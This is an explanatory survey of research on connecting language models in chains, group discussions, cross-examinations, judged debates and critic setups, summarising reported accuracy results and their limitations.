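# What happens when one language model's output is fed to another

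## How researchers connect language models, and what they measure

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most people use one at a time, typing something and getting a reply. Researchers also connect them, so that text from one model enters the input of another model or a second copy of the same one. We call this an exchange. Some researchers build exchanges hoping to get better answers. Others want to help a human or a weaker model check a stronger model's work when they could not check it unaided. Experiments on whether exchanges achieve these aims have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers connect the models in quite different ways and compare the results with quite different baselines.

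### How text from one model reaches another

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program around the model selects a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until it selects a stop token or the text reaches a length limit. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that the prompt is the text that conditions this process, such as instructions, a question, examples or documents. The prompt must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once.

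Language models usually choose each next token partly at random, a step researchers call sampling. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through a toy example with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model assigns a probability of 0.659 to "cat", 0.242 to "ball" and 0.099 to "car", and the program picks one at random with those probabilities. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities. At half the normal temperature, "cat" is picked nearly nine times in ten, while higher temperatures make the three words more equally likely. Over an answer of several hundred tokens, the effects of these random choices add up, so a model can solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. Without sampling, two copies of one model given the same prompt would produce nearly the same answer.

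To connect two models, the experimenter copies the output of one into the prompt of the other. In most experiments nothing else passes between them. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, write the minimal case as a function, which in slightly simplified notation is

answer = *f*(*C*, *O*)

Here *f* is the receiver, the model that reads the message and may change its answer. *C* is the receiver's context, which consists of the task, the instructions and often its own earlier answer. *O* is the text that the other model, the peer, has already produced. Laustsen and colleagues call the receiver a "judge", but most other researchers use that word only for whoever decides a debate. More complex exchanges apply the same function many times, with different rules about what goes into *C* and *O*.

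The formulation can also be used to measure influence. Laustsen and colleagues had models label short texts, for instance as sarcastic or literal, and explain each label. They ran every text ten times to estimate how often a model chose each label by itself. Then they showed the receiver its own answer next to an opposing answer from a peer, ran the text ten more times, and took the difference between the two rates. If a receiver labels a remark sarcastic in two runs out of ten when alone, and in nine out of ten after reading a peer's argument that it is sarcastic, the shift is 0.7. A receiver that switches from a right answer to a wrong one scores as high as one that corrects itself.

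### Chains, pairs, groups and debates

The simplest arrangement is a chain, in which each step's output becomes the next step's input. Wu, Terry and Cai (2021), in *AI Chains*, used chains to get around the limits of a single prompt. In one example, which starts from blunt feedback on a student's presentation, the first step lists the problems, the second suggests remedies for each, and the third writes everything up as a friendly paragraph. A single prompt for the whole job produced a mostly impersonal text that lacked concrete suggestions for all three problems. In a study with 20 participants, people got better results with chains about 82% of the time, although both interfaces used the same model. Participants could edit the text between steps, so the figure reflects human help as well as the division of the task.

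Tools for building chains followed quickly. *PromptChainer* (2022) introduced a visual editor for them, and *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) lists several other tools, including LangChain, a programming library. In *Language Model Cascades* (July 2022), Dohan, Xu and colleagues proposed a general way to describe chains, as programs whose variables hold text and whose steps draw that text from language models. They tried it on the game Twenty Questions, with one model playing both parts. "Alice" held a concept such as "apple", "Bob" asked yes-or-no questions, and a filter removed the concept from Alice's replies if it appeared there. Bob found the answer in 29% of the tasks.

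Later experimenters have also used chains to study the text itself. In a transmission chain, each model rewrites or continues the text it receives from the previous one, and the researcher looks at what has changed by the end.

Two models can exchange a single message, as in the sarcasm experiment, or go back and forth for many turns. When there are three or more models, or two that both revise their answers, the exchange is a group discussion. Papers usually call this "multi-agent debate", although the models don't have to take sides and no outsider gives a verdict. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many others have followed. Several copies of a model answer a question independently. The experimenter then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt, asks for an updated response,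 and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds.

One example concerns a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. In the first round, one copy of the model got 595 and the other got 225 after trial and error with an unknown. After reading the first copy's solution, the second corrected its number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. The two copies agreed on 595 only after another round.

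In cross-examination, one model makes a claim and a second model questions it, looking for contradictions. The questions cover the claim and things that would follow from it. The second model, which can be a copy of the first, then decides whether to believe the claim.

In a judged debate, two models argue against each other and a separate judge, human or model, decides. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, trace the idea to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues and distinguish it from group discussion. In their version, a proposer solves a programming or logic problem and argues for the solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer before the same judge without a critic.

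### What varies between experiments

Experiments that share a name can have very different designs. Du and colleagues mostly paired copies of the same model, while Laustsen and colleagues also paired models from different companies. Same-model pairings limit what researchers can measure. A model that gives a text the same label on all ten runs never disagrees with its copy, so for these pairings Laustsen and colleagues could use only the texts whose labels had varied between runs.

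Exchanges range from a single message to long conversations, and the order in which the models speak also matters. Elasky and colleagues had both debaters speak at the same time in each round, so each could respond to speeches from earlier rounds but not to the other's current speech.

Many studies of judged debate assign each debater an answer to defend. Assigning answers guarantees a disagreement, but it can weaken the consultancy baseline, because a consultant may have to defend an answer it would not have given. Elasky and colleagues let both sides defend the answer they preferred, which makes consultancy a stronger competitor and any advantage of debate more convincing.

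Researchers also have to decide how the system produces a final answer. In a pair, the receiving model may give it. Groups often vote after the last round, some systems have another model combine the answers, and in a judged debate the judge decides. What researchers can measure depends on whether the correct answer is known. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic puzzles because a program can check the solutions, and they scored the judge against those checks. An open-ended conversation may have no right answer, so researchers track topics, wording or agreement instead.

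### Fair comparisons

Beating one unaided answer is weak evidence that an exchange itself helps, because the exchange uses more computation, and a single model often does better with more computation too. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B solved 25.6% of a set of difficult arithmetic word problems when it answered once, 58.8% after group discussion, and 61.0% when it revised its own work with no peer.

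Another baseline is the majority vote, in which the experimenter samples many independent answers and takes the most common one. When all the samples come from one model, papers call this "self-consistency". In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared discussion with a vote over the same number of answers. Three copies discussing for three rounds write nine answers, so the vote used nine independent samples. Averaged over 23 models and four tasks, one model alone scored 80.4%, discussion 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Discussion therefore improved on a lone model by four points but did not improve on the vote.

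Whether two methods have an equal budget depends on how the budget is measured. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, discussion and voting generated about the same amount of text, but discussion processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because each copy reread the others' answers in every round. The growing transcript also sometimes overflowed the context window without warning, which made discussion appear to score 1.8 points below voting. The gap disappeared when the researchers fixed the problem.

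Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one model with five multi-model arrangements on questions that require linking several facts, holding constant the number of tokens spent on intermediate reasoning. With 500 reasoning tokens, the single model scored an average of 39.0% and the best arrangement, a debate, 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the single model did worse, scoring 29.0% against 37.0%.

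Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect little benefit from messages. A message *M* computed from a context *C* cannot carry more information about the correct answer *Y* than *C* does, or *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*). The argument assumes an ideal reader of *C*. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, and Tran and Kiela accept that dividing the work well could then help.

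Connected models sometimes outperform a single model even when both have the same computing budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations with matched computation on tasks that involve tools and many steps. Compared with a single model, the results ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, to 70.0% worse on planning, where each step depends on the last.

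### Why a vote is hard to beat

One argument for majority voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group choosing between two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), if each member has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and the members' errors are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (through odd sizes), and its probability of being right approaches 1.

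If three models are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. In general, when each of three models is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With nine models that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when each model is right less than half the time, so three models that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

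A vote also shows the size of the majority. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that a majority of 14 independent advisers, each 70% accurate, is right 93.8% of the time, but only 84.5% of the time when the advisers split eight to six. Someone who sees the split knows to be more careful, but there is no split to see if the advisers have discussed the question until they all agree.

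These figures assume that errors are independent, which is often untrue of language models. Li and Hai (2026) found in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that a vote among three samples of one model gained almost nothing on yes-or-no checking tasks. Discussion removes independence by design, since each answer after the first round depends on the others. It has to make up for that loss by correcting errors that a vote would leave in place.

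### What researchers expect from an exchange

Du and colleagues, and many later researchers, think that models reach better answers when they read each other's reasoning and revise their own. Supporters of cross-examination expect questions to expose errors, because a false claim is hard to keep consistent with everything that follows from it. Advocates of judged debate hope that two opposed models will point out each other's mistakes well enough for a weaker judge to find the truth. Sceptics think that an exchange mostly reproduces the models' own tendencies, whatever the topic.

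## The view that models reach better answers by discussing them

Supporters of discussion want copies of a language model to read each other's reasoning as well as their final answers, so that a model can find a wrong step and sometimes reach an answer that none of the copies gave at the start. A majority vote uses only the final answers. Du and colleagues use two comparisons to explain why the copies should read each other's answers. A student may solve an exam problem in two ways, gaining confidence if the results match and looking for a mistake if they differ. Similarly, a biographer consults several sources and looks more closely wherever they conflict.

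### One question through two rounds

The experimenter asks each copy to explain its answer, then gives each copy the others' answers and explanations and asks it to revise its own. After the last round, the copies nearly always give the same answer, which the experimenter takes as the result.

One test question is about hotel laundry. Each room has two sheets, one comforter, two pillow cases per sheet and two towels per pillow case, and the copies had to count the pieces in 80 rooms. In the first round, copy A counted 2 + 1 + 4 + 8 = 15 pieces per room and answered 80 × 15 = 1,200. Copy B noted that there were twice as many pillow cases as sheets but entered 2 instead of 4, which also halved the towels. It got 2 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 9 pieces per room, or 720 in total.

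In the second round, each copy received the other's solution. Copy B recounted with 4 pillow cases and 8 towels and changed its answer to 1,200, which is correct. Copy A kept its answer of 1,200 but misidentified copy B's original error, writing that copy B had the right number of pieces per room and had only multiplied wrongly.

In another example, both models began with a wrong answer. They had to work out how long it takes to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute if a forced restart 40% of the way through takes 20 minutes and the download then has to begin again. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT added 40 minutes for the lost download, 20 for the restart and 100 for the whole file, and got the correct 160, which a vote between the original answers could not have produced.

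The wording of the prompt affects how quickly the copies agree. Du and colleagues found the models rather "agreeable" and suggested this may come from training on human feedback. When the prompt encouraged each copy to give more weight to its own solution, the copies took longer to agree and their final answers were better.

### The gains in 2023

Du and colleagues tested discussion on six tasks, mostly using three copies of the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT and two rounds of discussion. Three tasks tested reasoning. The models had to evaluate arithmetic expressions such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, solve grade-school word problems, and choose a good chess move, which a chess program scored. The other three tasks tested factual accuracy. The models had to write short biographies of computer scientists, answer exam questions from a collection called MMLU, and name a legal chess move.

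| Task | One answer | Revising alone | Majority vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (% correct) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| Word problems (% correct) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Chess move quality (engine score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies (% accurate) | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| MMLU (% correct) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves (% valid) | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

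Discussion scored highest on every task, but some of the margins are small for the size of the tests. With only 100 word problems, each score has a standard error of about four points, as large as discussion's lead over the vote. The lead on arithmetic is much harder to attribute to chance. Du and colleagues left the vote out of the three factual tasks because the responses were hard to compare. That is a good reason for biographies, but answers to multiple-choice exam questions are easy to compare.

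On arithmetic, accuracy kept rising with the number of copies, and it rose with the number of rounds up to four. With five or more copies, the responses no longer fitted in the prompt, so ChatGPT summarised them first, which improved the results. Giving the copies different roles, such as professor, doctor and mathematician, raised the MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2%.

These results are for a model from early 2023. In the 2026 experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, even small models working alone did so well on arithmetic that discussion did not improve their results. Discussion still beat a single model by 3.3 points on grade-school word problems and 6.6 on MMLU, but a vote over the same number of answers did as well. More rounds also helped less than in 2023. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat through round five.

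### Why invented facts might drop out

Language models often state invented facts as fluently as true ones, and asking a model how sure it is may not help. When Du and colleagues asked the copies how sure they were, they expressed high confidence in answers that contradicted each other. Comparing the copies was more informative. They gave the same answer and were hard to talk out of it when the model knew a fact well, but gave different answers and soon changed them when it didn't. Du and colleagues suggest that the ease of persuading a model could serve as a measure of its confidence.

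Agreement between samples can be evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model gives a scientist's correct birth year in 40% of its samples and each of ten wrong years in 6%. Two independent samples agree on the correct year with probability 0.4² = 0.16, and on the same wrong year with probability 10 × 0.06² = 0.036. When they agree, they are right about 82% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample.

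A vote could use the same pattern if the question were only about the year, but a biography contains many facts in different words and orders, so there is no obvious way to count votes. In a discussion, each copy can compare the texts and drop or correct conflicting details, as Du and colleagues observed in their biographies. However, ChatGPT scored each biography by checking it against a list of facts from Wikipedia, so the scoring would miss any false detail about something not on the list.

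The argument also depends on wrong answers differing from one another. If the model in the made-up case always gave the same wrong year when it erred, two samples that agreed would be right only 31% of the time, and discussion between two wrong copies would reveal no disagreement. Discussion can also spread a mistake that only one copy made. In one example, a concert-goer reports an audience of 48, which overstates the true number by 20%. One copy correctly divided 48 by 1.2 and got 40. The other subtracted 20% from 48 and got 38.4. After reading the second copy's solution, the first changed its answer to 38.4.

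### Assigning a model to disagree

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, found that a model reviewing its own work rarely comes up with a new idea once it has settled on a solution, even a wrong one. They call this "Degeneration-of-Thought". Their remedy is to give two debaters opposed roles. The affirmative side answers, the negative side is told to disagree and give its own answer, and a judge stops the debate once it finds a satisfactory solution, or chooses one after three rounds. Although a judge decides the outcome, the aim is the same as in group discussion, to get a better answer out of the same model.

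One puzzle was to find how many turns circle A makes when it rolls once around the outside of circle B, which has three times its radius. GPT-3.5 divided the circumference of B by that of A and got 3. When it reviewed its own work, it confirmed the formula, the calculation and the answer. In the debate, the negative side objected that A also travels once around B, which adds a turn and makes 4. The answer of 4 is correct because the centre of A moves along a circle with four times A's radius.

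On 200 puzzles of this kind, GPT-3.5 answered 26.0% correctly by itself, 27.5% after reviewing its own work, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with the debate. The stronger GPT-4 got 51.0% without debate. Liang and colleagues also tested Chinese sentences that are easy to translate too literally. GPT-3.5 translated one military sentence as "Eat up an enemy division" and kept that wording after reviewing it. The debate produced "Eliminate an enemy division". On sentences with ambiguous words, human raters gave the debate's translations an average of 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for GPT-3.5 alone and 3.41 for GPT-4.

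Liang and colleagues chose both tasks because the obvious answer is usually wrong, which favours any method that tells a model to contradict it. The same instruction could do harm on questions where the first answer is usually right. Even on the translation task, telling the debaters to disagree on every point gave worse results than a milder instruction, and so did forcing debates to continue after the judge would have stopped them. Going from two debaters to four lowered the human rating from 3.69 to 3.49. Liang and colleagues attributed this to the longer transcripts, in which debaters lost track of each other's views. Du and colleagues had found that more copies helped, but they summarised the text when the group grew large.

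### Ten thousand communities

The most extensive recent evidence for discussion comes from El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*. They simulated more than 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents. Each agent was a copy of a language model with its own background. In each main experiment, all the agents ran on the same small model, either GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama-3.1-8B. Some communities answered competition mathematics problems with two options, and each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem. Others agreed or disagreed with political statements, and each agent spoke for a person with a particular background and personality.

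A network determined which agents exchanged messages. Each connection was labelled friendly or unfriendly, and the prompt accordingly told the agent whether it tends to agree or disagree with the source of each message. In each of eight rounds, every agent read its latest messages, chose a side and wrote two sentences defending it.

El and colleagues describe the agents' choices with a formula adapted from the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. In its simplest form, the probability that an agent chooses option A is

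*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*h*)), where *h* = *β* × (net pull of its neighbours) + *g*

Each friendly neighbour adds 1 to the net pull if it is on side A and subtracts 1 if it is on side B. Unfriendly neighbours have the opposite effect. The number *β* measures how strongly the agent responds to this pressure, and *g* is the agent's own leaning. For example, suppose an agent has no leaning, *β* = 0.5, and four friendly neighbours, three on side A and one on side B. The net pull is 2, so *h* = 1 and the agent chooses A with probability 0.73. If an unfriendly neighbour also argues for B, *h* rises to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82.

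The simple formula predicted the agents' behaviour poorly until El and colleagues let friendly and unfriendly connections differ in strength. The improved version scored between 75% and 86% at predicting an agent's next choice, on a measure where always predicting no change scores 50%. Friendly neighbours had much more influence than unfriendly ones. In most cases, though, even unfriendly neighbours' arguments pulled agents slightly toward those neighbours' side.

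El and colleagues tracked whole communities by asking each agent for its choice five times per round and averaging the results on a scale from −1 to +1. They distinguished three regimes. In indifference, the agents' choices vary from sample to sample, so the average is near zero. In polarization, the agents choose consistently but split into opposing camps, so the average is also near zero. In consensus, nearly all of them consistently choose the same side. Most communities started closer to indifference and moved toward consensus, while a smaller number became polarized. The regimes are relative, because El and colleagues set the boundaries separately for each model and type of question so that each regime would contain a third of the observations.

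On the mathematics problems, more communities switched from a wrong majority to a right one than the reverse for all four models, and the improvement was strong for all but Llama. This is good evidence for discussion, because it improved on what was already the majority answer of 32 agents. But the design left unusual room for improvement, because El and colleagues picked the questions on which the agents' answers varied most and told the agents to answer on instinct, without working anything out. The two-sentence messages may have supplied some of the reasoning the agents had been told to skip. A later experiment put GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in one community of 64 agents, but it tested whether the formula could predict their choices, not whether discussion made them more accurate.

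El and colleagues attribute the improvement to the stronger pull of agents with the correct answer. For GPT-4o-mini, the part of the fitted pull specific to friendly neighbours was 2.29 when the neighbour was right and 1.98 when it was wrong, and the other three models showed a gap in the same direction. This gap doesn't establish that correct arguments are more persuasive, because the formula includes only the side each neighbour took, not what it wrote. A similar gap would appear if all neighbours had equal influence and the agents had some tendency, beyond what *g* captures, to move toward the right answer on their own.

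The political statements had no correct answer, but the communities still tended to move right. El and colleagues used six statements that left-leaning respondents would agree with, such as "Billionaires should not exist in a just society", and six that right-leaning respondents would agree with, so that a habit of agreeing with everything would not look like a political shift. Over eight rounds, the share of communities with a right-leaning majority rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma, from 52% to 67% for Qwen and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini. For Llama it stayed near 53%. El and colleagues attribute the drift to biases in the underlying models that interaction amplifies. GPT-4o-mini's communities began mostly on the left and still moved right, so the drift did not simply follow the initial majority.

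## The view that one model can expose another's errors by questioning it

In cross-examination, the second model tests the first model's claim with questions and, unlike in group discussion, gives no answer of its own. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, took the idea from courtrooms, where a lawyer tries to lead a witness into contradicting an earlier statement. Other researchers train critic models to describe the faults in an answer so that a person can check them. Both approaches assume that mistakes are easier to find than to avoid.

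### Three stages of questioning

Cohen and colleagues call the two models the examiner and the examinee. In the setup stage, a program gives the examiner the claim and instructions to test it. The examiner writes questions, which the program passes to the examinee one at a time. The program then shows the examiner the answers and asks whether it has follow-up questions. This stage repeats until the examiner has no more questions or reaches a limit of five turns. In the last stage, the examiner must call the claim "correct" or "incorrect", but in 9% to 15% of cases it gave neither verdict, and the experimenters counted these as rejections.

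One examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asked who the god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, whether Hera is connected with marriage, and whether other gods are. The examinee then named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and described Hera as Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. After a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, the examiner concluded that the original claim was incorrect.

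The method relies on such contradictions. A model may answer "Hera" to one question and still give the right name when asked about the same fact in another way. The examiner checks the examinee's statements against each other, so it needs no outside source of facts. When the same model plays both roles, with different instructions, the examiner can't be succeeding only because it has more information.

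Examiners asked six or seven questions on average. Many questions rephrased the claim, while others broke it into parts. To test a claim that Edmund is the second oldest of the Pevensie children in C. S. Lewis's novel, an examiner asked about their birth order, their ages, and who came second. In a sample of 96 examinations, ChatGPT broke claims down this way about 75% of the time and GPT-3 about 10%.

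### The results in 2023

Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of four collections: LAMA (factual sentences to complete), TriviaQA (trivia questions), Natural Questions (real users' queries), and PopQA (questions built from simple facts about people and things). ChatGPT and GPT-3 each examined their own claims, and ChatGPT also examined those of LLaMA-7B, a smaller model.

The two simple baselines were asking the model "Are you sure?" after it had answered and telling it beforehand to answer "I don't know" if unsure. Precision is the percentage of rejected claims that were false, and recall is the percentage of false claims that the method rejected. The table gives precision, then recall, for GPT-3.

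| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 74.8 / 17.9 | 80.3 / 19.8 | 74.9 / 20.7 | 74.6 / 22.7 |
| "I don't know" allowed | 43.0 / 42.1 | 47.9 / 45.7 | 60.9 / 45.3 | 52.1 / 37.6 |
| One examination | 78.8 / 69.9 | 81.6 / 64.6 | 70.5 / 66.6 | 75.5 / 69.1 |
| No follow-up questions | 76.4 / 71.1 | 78.7 / 64.8 | 66.6 / 70.1 | 70.9 / 65.8 |
| Majority of three examinations | 80.7 / 77.9 | 83.1 / 72.1 | 79.3 / 76.8 | 82.2 / 71.4 |

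Asking "Are you sure?" caught only about one false claim in five, while a single examination caught about two in three. Examination worked better still with ChatGPT, which got about 191 of the 1,000 LAMA questions wrong. Taking the majority verdict of three examinations caught about 145 of those errors and rejected about 22 true claims, while asking "Are you sure?" caught about 48 errors and rejected about 10 true claims.

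Cohen and colleagues report a large drop when they removed the follow-up questions, but they measure it against the majority verdict of three examinations. Compared with a single examination that included follow-ups, precision fell by two to five points and recall rose on three of the four collections. The three examinations differed because the program sampled their follow-up questions at random, so without follow-ups they would probably all have given the same verdict. Much of the reported drop may therefore come from the lack of a majority vote.

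### Questioning newer models

Cross-examination has worked less well on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares it with other ways of finding faulty reasoning in two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. It measures each method by AUC, the probability that the method rates a random faulty answer as more suspect than a random sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. On mathematics, cross-examination scored 0.64 for the smaller model and 0.66 for the larger. On science, it scored 0.53 for the smaller model. GPT-4o, which judged the smaller model's reasoning without questioning the model, scored 0.75 on mathematics and 0.70 on science. On the larger model's mathematics, GPT-4o and cross-examination tied.

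Some designers keep the questions but check the answers against something other than the model's memory. *Cross-Examination Framework* (2026) draws its questions from a source document to test whether a text produced from it, such as a translation, keeps the facts. It allows only questions for which the correct answer, according to the document, is "yes". When the model could also write questions with the answer "no", it answered "yes" to 5.6% of those after rereading the same document.

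The largest recent experiment, *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), tests how well models write questions. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioned each other over 3,600 rounds. The questioner saw the opponent's earlier mistakes and had to supply a reference answer and a way to verify it. A panel of three other models had to approve each question before the opponent saw it. GPT-5.5 exposed an error with 23.1% of its questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 with 4.4%. The panel rejected 30.0% of Claude's questions, although Claude answered 91.3% of its opponents' questions correctly. Some of the rejected questions came with calculations that contradicted the reference answer. Cohen and colleagues' method has no such panel to catch an examiner's badly made questions.

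The weaknesses that questioners exposed were mostly real. Once a model had failed in a subject, it got 18.3% of later questions in that subject wrong when a different model wrote them, compared with 3.6% in subjects where it had not failed.

### Errors that never produce a contradiction

In about 80% of the sampled cases where Cohen and colleagues' examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered some of the questions falsely. One claim was that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. When the examiner asked how many corners it has, the examinee repeated this answer and added that three edges meet at each corner, which is true of a cube. These answers are consistent with each other, so checking only for contradictions cannot show that they are false.

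Models often repeat the same error when asked a question again, and better models do not necessarily do so less often. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen more answers to each question a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a similar contrast on financial questions. Qwen3-8B, the most accurate of three models, gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 19% of the questions, nearly two thirds of its errors. The less accurate Llama-3.1-8B did so on 5%, about an eighth of its errors. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude that current detection methods detect consistency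 rather than correctness.

These experiments repeated the same question, but different questions can reveal more. *SAC3* (2023) describes a model that answered that 3691 was not prime, giving 7 and 19 as divisors, but correctly answered that it was prime when the question was worded differently. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B could often give two facts about scientists separately but failed a question that combined them. A method that measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning detected these failures at close to chance level, with an AUC of about 0.52. Asking about each fact separately could in principle expose them.

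Using a different model as the examiner may also help. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But an examiner that rejects a claim based on its own knowledge is no longer relying on contradictions, and its verdict is only as reliable as that knowledge.

Contradictions can also mislead an examiner, because models sometimes abandon correct answers under questioning. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 31.5% to as low as 19.1% after repeated replies of "You are wrong", and from 31.6% to 26.8% after repeated replies of "Are you sure?". *Not One Belief* (2026) finds that an unexplained challenge makes answers unstable without making them more accurate, while asking again leaves errors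 in place. An examiner therefore has to ask about the facts without pressing the examinee to change its answer.

### Critics that help people find mistakes

A written criticism can be useful even if the critic is often wrong, as long as a person can check it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to find flaws in summaries that covered one aspect of a text. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critic pointed out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

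Human evaluators looked for flaws in summaries, unaided or with eight criticisms from the model. With the criticisms, they found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. To check that evaluators were not just accepting whatever the model wrote, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of the summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. The models could tell good summaries from poor ones better than they could explain what was wrong, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

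OpenAI's researchers then applied the idea to computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so that other criticisms could be compared with a known fault. They used the programmers' ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT. One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT detected that a folder with a similar name would pass the check.

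CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than programmers who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. When the errors were ChatGPT's own rather than inserted, raters preferred the models' criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a human had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, reviewers who read the criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without a critic, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and reading the criticism may have influenced the reviewers.

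### Invented faults

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer lists of faults included more real bugs but also more false ones. Programmers working with CriticGPT found about as much as it did alone. They reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did, but more than programmers working without it.

OpenAI's later code reviewer gives up some real bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want a comment to appear only if its expected value is positive:

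value = *P*(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − *P*(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose that an uncaught bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average, but one with a 10% chance wastes 8 minutes (6 − 5 − 9 = −8). The reviewer can also read the whole project and run code, which helped it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

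Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is good evidence that the comments are useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. The same underlying model writes and reviews code, so it could repeat its own mistakes. Comments on code written entirely by the model led to a change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for human code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but they also found that giving it less compute reduced its performance more on model-written code.

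A critic trained to judge answers correctly may still invent faults. If it only has to say whether an answer is correct, it can guess and be right half the time, as *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out. Some researchers therefore judge criticisms by their effects. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a stronger model revises its answer after reading a weaker critic's comments, which enter the training data only if they are relevant and the new answer is correct. *ExecuCritic* (2026) bases the critic's reward on the results of running the program. Both methods need a correct answer or a working test during training, and people often lack these for the tasks where they most need a critic.

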